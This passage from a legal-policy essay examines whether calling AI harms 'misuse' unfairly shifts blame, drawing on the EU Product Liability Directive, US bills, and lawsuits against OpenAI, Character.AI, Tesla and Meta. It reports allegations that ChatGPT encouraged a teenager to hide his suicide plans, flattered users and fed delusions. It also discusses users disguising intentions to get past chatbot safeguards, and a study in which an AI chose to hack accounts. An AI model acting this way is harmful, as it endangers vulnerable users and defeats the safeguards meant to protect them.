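European law addresses foreseeable misuse both before and after harm occurs. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must evaluate the risks of using the system for its intended purpose and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must then eliminate or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, control any that remain, and give deployers the information they need.

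The order of these steps favours changing the product over warning people about it, much as the Third Restatement does. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and only in high-risk systems. The companion app probably isn't one, although a tool that screens job applicants is.

Article 9 isn't yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

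The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will give more direct help to people who have suffered harm. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

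Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble says includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. The foreseeability rule isn't new, since the 1985 directive already referred to the use that one could reasonably expect. The important change for AI is that developers can no longer argue that software falls outside the law.

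Several other provisions affect the misuse defence. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim, so a clause in the terms that puts all risk on the user wouldn't affect the victim's claim. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim, but the victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate it. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once Article 9 applies, a provider's failure to consider an obvious misuse could therefore help the victim's case.

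The man with the companion app would still have difficulty claiming. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so loneliness and lost friendships wouldn't be enough. The preamble also excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product, and a developer might argue that its chatbot's replies are information too. That argument seems weak if the complaint is about how the company trained the system to behave, but stronger if it is about a factual error in one answer.

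### American bills that would settle the point for AI

Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault, so they can still raise misuse as a defence.

Bills in Congress take conflicting approaches to AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Developers could be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill would also restrict terms of service that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

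Misuse appears in the bill mainly as a ground for making deployers liable. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Many companies use the word more broadly. An employer that deliberately turned a transcription tool into a lie detector for job interviews could be liable for the results. An employer that trusted the tool's transcripts too much would not be an intentional misuser, and neither would a lonely man at home. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

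Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI tools to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish specified information about how their models work and where they fail. Reckless developers would not be protected. The rationale is that a doctor who knows a tool's limits is better placed than its developer to catch a mistake in a particular case. That is plausible if the doctor has time to check, and the bill has the merit of making developers disclose weaknesses in return for protection. It would not cover companies whose customers are ordinary members of the public, and it faces the same deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

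The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An AI agent that deleted a stranger's files while carrying out a harmless instruction would be a clear case. The developer couldn't blame the user, because the user hadn't asked for the files to be deleted.

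It is less clear whose intention would matter when the user wants the harm. A man who requests a deepfake of a female colleague intends the result, but a developer that had forbidden such images could say it never intended them. She would have no claim against the developer under this rule if courts looked to the user's intention, but she might have one if they looked to the developer's, and she could use the developer's usage policy to help prove it. Either way, a rule limited to third parties would not cover people harmed by their own conversations with a chatbot, who would have to rely on ordinary design defect law.

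## The misuse defence in lawsuits over AI products

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their son's suicide. They are relying on ordinary product liability law, and OpenAI answered that he had misused ChatGPT. No jury has decided whether that is a good defence in a case about a chatbot, but juries have heard similar arguments from Tesla and social media companies.

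### What the Raine family alleges

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers bring seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say he spent less than an hour a day on it in December and nearly four hours a day by March. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, encouraged him to hide his plans from his family and offered to write the first draft of a suicide note.

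The lawyers describe ChatGPT as "functioning exactly as designed" and the death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". These choices include humanlike mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations and a memory that stored intimate details. Adam used GPT-4o, but he died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made the model notorious for sycophancy. The family therefore has to show that the earlier version was already dangerous.

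Their most specific allegation is about OpenAI's written instructions for its models. In 2022, according to the lawyers, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those instructions with the Model Spec, which told the assistant to let people "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care with them instead.

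These instructions seem less reckless when read in full. Both versions required the model to offer crisis resources and barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. A flat refusal could leave a desperate person feeling more alone. The lawyers point out that Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, but he may have written more because he was getting worse. Which instructions were better hardly matters to the misuse defence, because OpenAI wrote instructions for conversations about suicide and so must have expected people to have them.

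### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* quotes the central sentence, which attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, OpenAI accused Raine of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide and self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also relied on a clause in its terms that limits its liability.

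Lawyers usually plead every defence they might need, because they can lose the ones they leave out, so the list doesn't show which defence OpenAI would argue hardest at trial. The defences also need different evidence. OpenAI could probably prove unauthorised use by producing its terms and Adam's date of birth. Unforeseeable use is much harder to prove, but under California's rules it is the only kind on the list that could completely defeat a design defect claim.

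The rule on parental permission has little to do with how Adam came to harm. A parent who had given permission might have watched him more closely, but OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025, after his death. The rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm has a different weakness, since the person who breaks it is often the one in danger.

OpenAI's argument about the safety measures is probably its strongest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings. A safer design might not have helped him if he hid the danger well, but if almost any excuse worked, that would be evidence of a defect. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning at all.

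The chat transcripts should help settle this disagreement. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

OpenAI's lawyers also counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This figure helps OpenAI, since a product that only isolated him would not have kept telling him to talk to other people. It also helps the family, because it suggests that the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Jurors may want to know what OpenAI thought should happen after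 repeated referrals.

Part of OpenAI's answer is about causation, not misuse. The company cited Adam's statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. If jurors concluded that he would have died anyway, OpenAI could win without showing that he did anything wrong. But if they concluded that ChatGPT made an existing danger worse, they could still find that its design was a substantial factor in his death.

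The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, found it amazing that OpenAI would blame Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, reports that Edelson also accused OpenAI of ignoring evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing. His point about programming is convincing for the hours Adam spent confiding in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's instructions allowed for. It is less convincing for any deliberate attempt to get round the safeguards, because OpenAI had not designed ChatGPT to invite such attempts.

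### The cases grouped with Raine

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge was assigned. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerged in court.

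The group has since grown to 19 suits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. In October, families' lawyers filed four more suits, which they expect to join the group. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

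The lawyers who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, but they will fit some cases better than others. Zane Shamblin was 23, so he didn't need a parent's permission. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), he indicated to ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and it replied with an approving farewell. If that is accurate, he was not hiding his intentions, at least by then.

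A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes the allegation that OpenAI's design fed the mentally unwell man's delusions and drove him to violence. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He refused on the procedural ground that a similar case in state court would not resolve all the claims, so the ruling does not show how he views misuse as a defence.

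### Garcia v. Character Technologies

K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says that early AI cases are testing whether consumer apps are products or services, and whether to treat the harms as design defects, inadequate warnings or foreseeable misuse. In a Florida case against the company behind Character.AI, the court answered the first question but not the second.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her lawyers later described the case to the Superior Court of California as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. She alleged that Character.AI's designers had made its chatbots seem human, that her son had become dependent on them, and that the company had not done enough to protect children.

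Character Technologies sought dismissal mainly by arguing that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output and that the app was not a product, rather than by pointing to anything Sewell had done. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

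Conway's distinction could matter in later cases. Charbel Habib, who filed one of the October suits in San Francisco, told KQED that ChatGPT had led his fifteen-year-old son Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions. Under Conway's approach, it would be hard to claim that the idea itself harmed Mathias, because people can find pessimistic philosophy in any library. Her approach would better fit a claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep a distressed boy talking.

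Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) finds a similar pattern in two rulings. The courts asked whether particular features worked like the safeguards, warnings and controls that product liability law already covers, rather than whether software in general is a product. This makes it harder for a company to describe a whole conversation as misuse, because it has to explain each feature the plaintiff complains about.

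In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families and didn't disclose the terms. No jury considered how much of the harm to attribute to the app, to Sewell or to anybody else.

### When the user harms someone else

In a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI's defence concerns a third party's crime. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Its spokesman, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI*, said that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime".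 The case has not reached a jury.

American courts are generally reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to stop another person's crime, so OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it had no duty to warn anyone about the gunman. Whether it "could not have known" is less clear. Probably no employee had read his conversations, but the court may also consider what a reasonable monitoring system would have found in them. If ChatGPT encouraged him, as alleged, OpenAI could have had a duty to design it not to, even if nobody at the company had a duty to call the police.

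OpenAI will find it harder to claim ignorance in another group of cases. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families have filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities.

OpenAI had banned the account in 2025, the usual penalty for misuse under its policies, but the ban did nothing to protect the people at the school. The company can fairly reply that most owners of the many accounts it flags will never shoot anyone, so reporting them all would overwhelm the police and expose many harmless people to suspicion. That argument is about where to set the threshold for reporting, and it doesn't make the shooting unforeseeable.

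### Suits by state attorneys general

State lawsuits largely avoid arguments about any one user's behaviour. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states used the same outside lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages, though each state filed in its own courts. Texas has since sued too, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

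The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The harms they cite include help with suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. They also point to the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people into depending on ChatGPT. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

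A user's misuse is a poor defence against a charge of deception. If OpenAI misled parents about the risks, nothing a particular teenager later typed changes that. The states are also complaining about a product that millions of people use, so OpenAI can't defend itself by going through one person's chat history. Florida's complaint cites the university shooting as an example of what an unsafe product can lead to, and the state may not have to prove that OpenAI is liable for those deaths.

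OpenAI could also argue that its claims were true, or that its published terms made the limits clear. The company says it designs its systems with "safety at every step", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

OpenAI's terms could cause it some trouble, however. The states object that OpenAI gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. A parent who saw those ratings might well assume that a sixteen-year-old could use ChatGPT, yet in *Raine* OpenAI relied on the rule that a sixteen-year-old needed a parent's permission. The ratings and the rule are compatible, since a parent who sees the ratings can still give permission. But a company that intends to rely on this rule should have some way of asking for permission.

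### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla has put this kind of defence to juries. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

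Tesla blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator. Angulo and the family of Benavides argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. They could argue this even though McGee had admitted that he wasn't a careful driver.

In August 2025, the jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which McGee's fault didn't reduce. Tesla owed about $243 million in total. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

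The jurors evidently thought that both the driver and Tesla were at fault, which seems more accurate than either side's account of the crash. But blaming the driver reduced what Tesla owed to a dead woman's family and an injured man, who had done nothing wrong and had to rely on McGee, with whom they had settled separately, for the rest. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a third party's contribution would not have reduced what the manufacturer owed them. In *Raine*, by contrast, the person OpenAI accuses of misuse is the one who died, so a reduction would at least depend on his own conduct.

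Tesla also won outright in April 2023, when a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb while Autopilot was on. Tesla argued that she had used Autopilot on city streets although the manual warned against it. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that they blamed distraction and thought the company had given clear warnings. Hsu was suing over her own injuries and, unlike Benavides and Angulo, had chosen to drive the car and received those warnings.

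### The social media trials

Lawsuits over addictive social media are a closer comparison for months of conversation with a chatbot than car crashes are, because the plaintiffs complain about features that worked as the companies intended. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury returned California's first verdict in one of these cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., alleged that features such as endless scrolling had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta and Google's YouTube as the defendants.

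K.G.M. started using Instagram at nine, in breach of Meta's minimum age of 13. OpenAI cites a similar rule against Adam Raine. The jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Her breach was a weak excuse for Meta, which knew that children often lied about their age. Both companies said they would appeal.

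Meta had also argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties came from her home life. According to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*, the companies and the next group of plaintiffs disagreed about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence resembles OpenAI's account of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. It can be relevant, because unhappiness may lead a child to spend more time online. But a company with millions of young users should expect some of them to have difficult lives.

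Also in March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The state's case was largely about deception, so it is the best available guide to the attorneys general's suits against OpenAI, though an imprecise one because the states' consumer protection laws differ and OpenAI made different promises.

Thousands of claims against social media companies were still pending in federal court in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). In August, Meta reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a "landmark" settlement of claims similar to many that the states now make against OpenAI. The settlement may have encouraged the states to sue, as Bernard and Hendrix suggest, but it doesn't decide any question of law for OpenAI.

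### How the defence has fared

The misuse defence has defeated claims where people used a product in a way the manufacturer had warned against, as in Hsu's case, or could not have foreseen, as the jury in *Bjoin* found about the use of a power saw on asbestos pipe. In *Benavides*, the driver's fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million, but Tesla was still liable. Meta was also found liable even though K.G.M. had broken its age rule. There are too few verdicts, and the products differ too much, to estimate how often the defence succeeds.

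There is even less evidence for chatbots, partly because the Character.AI cases settled. A settlement doesn't show that the company's defence was weak. Chambers points out that a defendant that eventually wins on the law may still have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before a trial. A company with a good defence might pay to avoid that. Families may also accept less than they hoped for to keep strangers from examining everything a dead child typed. Since the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Garcia and the other families received less because of what their children had done.

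## Does the label shift responsibility unfairly?

The verdicts so far show who had to pay in a few cases. They don't settle whether calling a harm misuse puts the burden on the wrong people. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Some harms come from an AI system doing what its developer built or trained it to do.
2. Usage policies, risk taxonomies and legal defences label some of these harms as misuse by the user.
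3. The label changes whom people expect to prevent such harms, report them and pay for them.
4. The developer is often better placed than the user to prevent them.

The conclusion is that the label puts the burden on the wrong party.

This doesn't quite follow, because someone could accept all four premises and still think that an adult who ignores a clear warning should bear the loss, even if the company could have prevented it more cheaply. The argument also needs a moral premise, roughly that a company that profits from a product ought to prevent the harm the product does when the company can do so at a reasonable cost. Most people would probably accept this for harm to children and bystanders, but it is more open to dispute for adults who knew the risk.

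### Whether a general-purpose system has a function at all

A critic of the first premise can argue that a general-purpose model has no fixed function, so it can't cause harm by fulfilling one. The objection doesn't apply to specialised products, such as the Starbucks scheduling software or an app that undresses people in photographs, or to habits that a general-purpose model picks up in training, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

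The objection also hurts developers more than it helps them. A developer that relies on it can no longer argue that a use was misuse because the chatbot wasn't meant for it.

### Who calls these harms misuse

Many classification schemes have a category other than misuse for these harms, which is a good objection to the second premise as it applies to taxonomies. The main exception is the fake nude image, which several schemes classify as malicious use even if the app was made to produce it. Hoffmann also describes doing homework with AI as misuse for "non-malicious purposes", although the only person it may harm is the student. The study leaves such cases out.

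The claim that the label shifts responsibility unfairly is much stronger for policies and legal defences. OpenAI cited misuse in its defence against a lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, and Elon Musk blamed Grok's users for pictures that Grok's editing feature made easy to produce.

Some users, however, deliberately get around safeguards. Suppose a man spends an evening trying one trick after another until a chatbot writes ransomware for him. The chatbot has given helpful answers, as its developer trained it to, but he has still misused it. The label is accurate here, so any objection has to be to how people use the label. As in the Raine case, it also matters how easily he got past the safeguards. If one weak excuse was enough, both he and the developer are at fault.

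### Whether blaming the user excuses the developer

Two parties can be responsible for the same harm. When a thief uses a stolen credit card, the thief is to blame, but American law lets the cardholder challenge any charge above $50. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that this rule gives banks a reason to invest in security. The banks pay for the theft even though it is still called fraud.

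The example shows that an accurate label need not shift the burden. But Congress had to pass a law to get this result, and no such law covers most harm from AI. When a court divides fault by percentages, the shares have to add up to 100, so a jury can't assign the user's share to the developer as well. Outside court, blame has no fixed total, and it is an empirical question whether people who blame a user think less about the company.

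Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people are often blamed unfairly for what automated systems do, even when they could only partly control them. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The stall warning then stopped because the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already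 knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet reached this plane.

Elish points out that under the certification standard, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. A developer does something similar when it defines proper use in its terms of service and then judges the user by that definition.

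Another of Elish's cases is the Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's built-in safety features would probably have braked in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

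Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The overdoses became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. So people don't always blame the nearest human, and Elish's cases can't show how often they do, because she picked them to illustrate an idea. The idea also fits some users better than others. A scammer controls the part of the process that makes it a scam, but the man with the companion app had no say in what the company rewarded.

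### Carbon footprints and opioids

Companies can also encourage people to see a problem as a matter of individual behaviour. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) contrasts explanations that focus on individuals with those that focus on rules and institutions. Chater and Loewenstein are behavioural scientists who used to favour policies aimed at individuals and now think this was a mistake. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. Nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. They think such campaigns draw attention away from measures like a carbon tax.

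They cite some experimental support. In one set of studies, telling people about a nudge towards green energy reduced their support for a carbon tax. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report what they had done to save energy became less supportive of such a tax. But a review of many studies found that such effects on support for policy were small, and support for the tax rose when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. A developer that adds a reminder to take breaks might similarly make regulation seem less urgent, but publishing how well the reminder works could undo the effect.

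Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, blamed the drug's users much more openly. In 2001 its president, Richard Sackler, wrote in an email that the company had to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible". Some people did abuse the drug by crushing the slow-release tablets to get the whole dose at once, which is a little like getting round a chatbot's safeguards. But some patients became addicted while taking the tablets as prescribed. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug by describing it as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers.

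The comparison with AI has limits. Purdue misled doctors about a known danger, and no court has found that an AI developer did anything comparable. Blaming abusers didn't protect Purdue in the end, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. But the case shows that a company can point to real misuse to distract people from what its product does to everyone else.

### How people divide blame between humans and machines

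Several experiments have tested how people divide blame when a machine is involved. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and an automated system shared the driving. If only one had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the human more.

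The human received about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale in two online studies, with 786 and 382 participants. The gap was 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles. It was only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000, and this result is the best guide to what Americans think.

In their study with 786 people, a machine seemed less at fault when there was also a person to blame. The machine received 68 points when its backup driver was another machine, but only 57 when the backup was a human who made the same mistake, even though the first machine had done exactly the same thing in both cases.

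In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave roughly 160 people in Britain and the US a scenario in which an AI system hacked into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the user's blame at 49.7 and the AI's at 73.7. The first gap is large by the usual statistical standards (0.96 standard deviations) and the second is moderate (0.48).

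So people seem to blame whoever chose the harmful act, rather than simply blaming the human. This is a sensible way to separate misuse from a system's own failure. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story in a further experiment, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one than before. It is reasonable to guess that an account of a harm that mentions only the user makes the user look more responsible.

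*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In between 27% and 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how one calculates it, some of the AI system's share went to the user or the victim rather than all of it going to the company. This clearly happens, but the range is too wide to show how common it is.

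People can also divide responsibility more finely when they think about it. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, many participants distinguished between the code, the programmers and the company.

None of these experiments tested the label directly by giving two groups the same story and calling it misuse for only one of them. Such a test would be cheap to run. The evidence so far supports the idea that blaming one party tends to reduce blame for another, but it doesn't show how much the word "misuse" contributes, and neither do the gaps in companies' investor filings.

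### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented them at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the accidents would.

Suppose an AI product harms 100 people a year and each loses $500,000, for a total of $50 million. The developer could spend $10 million a year on a design change that prevents 60% of the harm. That would prevent $30 million in losses, for a net gain of $20 million. Alternatively, the developer could leave the design alone and spend $2 million a year on warning users to be careful. If the warnings prevented 5% of the harm, they would prevent $2.5 million in losses, for a net gain of $0.5 million. The design change costs five times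 as much as the warnings, but its net gain is far larger.

The answer depends on the figures, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Net gain from the design change | Net gain from the warnings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $20 million | $0.5 million | Design change |
| The new design also costs other users $25 million in lost value | −$5 million | $0.5 million | Warnings |
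| The new design prevents only 20% of the harm | $0 | $0.5 million | Warnings |
| The warnings prevent 45% of the harm | $20 million | $20.5 million | Warnings |
| The product harms only 20 people a year | −$4 million | −$1.5 million | Neither |

Warnings would have to be surprisingly effective to be the better option on their own merits. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was only 1.4%. These trials weren't about AI warnings, but they give reason to doubt a figure like 45%. A developer is more likely to have a good case if the safer design would spoil the product for other people.

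A design change can also move harm elsewhere. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. The economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula later found that many people had switched to heroin. If half the people a safer companion app protected moved to a rival app and suffered the same harm there, the design change in the example would prevent 30% of the harm instead of 60%, and the net gain would fall to $5 million.

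Calabresi's approach is limited here because it addresses efficiency, not who deserves to pay. The easiest way to prevent a scam is usually for the scammer not to attempt it. The man with the companion app could also have stopped easily, at least in his first week. But he didn't know then what the company's training would do to him, and by the time he found out, stopping had become hard. The company could see the same pattern in thousands of customers.

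The party best placed to prevent the harm may also be neither the developer nor the user. Starbucks, for example, could have given its staff more notice of their shifts whatever its software recommended.

### What developers can't see

The main objection to making developers responsible is that they often lack context. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. This person may be a criminal or a security professional who protects the network, and both may ask in the same words. A developer that blocks the question stops both. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

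They suggest assessing a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The "Value Ratio" compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. The "Targetedness Ratio" compares how strongly the restriction affects each of them. Together they give, in effect:

(harm from misuse ÷ value of legitimate use) × (share of that harm prevented ÷ share of that value lost)

The result is the dollars of harm prevented for each dollar of legitimate value lost. A restriction is worth considering if the result is above 1, though this doesn't include the cost of building it.

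For example, suppose people ask a chatbot to write a million emails, of which 10,000 are scams. Each scam email does $50 of harm on average, and each honest one is worth $1 to its sender. A filter that blocks 90% of the scams and 2% of the honest emails prevents $450,000 of harm and destroys $19,800 of value, a ratio of about 23. A poor filter might catch 26% of the scams and block 9% of the honest emails, which were the rates of an early OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text. It would prevent $130,000 of harm at a cost of $89,100, a ratio of about 1.5. If each scam did only $30 of harm, this filter would do more harm than good.

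Anderljung and Hazell still favour restrictions in some cases, especially when the harm is severe, other measures don't work well enough, or the restriction hardly affects honest users. They would prefer some products not to exist, such as DeepNude, an early app for digitally undressing people in photographs.

The tradeoff is a strong objection when the developer has to tell bad users from good ones. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, so this is the case they have in mind. The objection is much weaker for harms that come from how the developer trained the system. The company behind the companion app can stop rewarding the system for long conversations without identifying its lonely customers, and the drawback is whatever enjoyment other customers lose. So the fourth premise is fairly secure for dependence and flattery. It is less secure for phishing, and it largely fails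 for open models once other people have downloaded them.

### The opposite mistake

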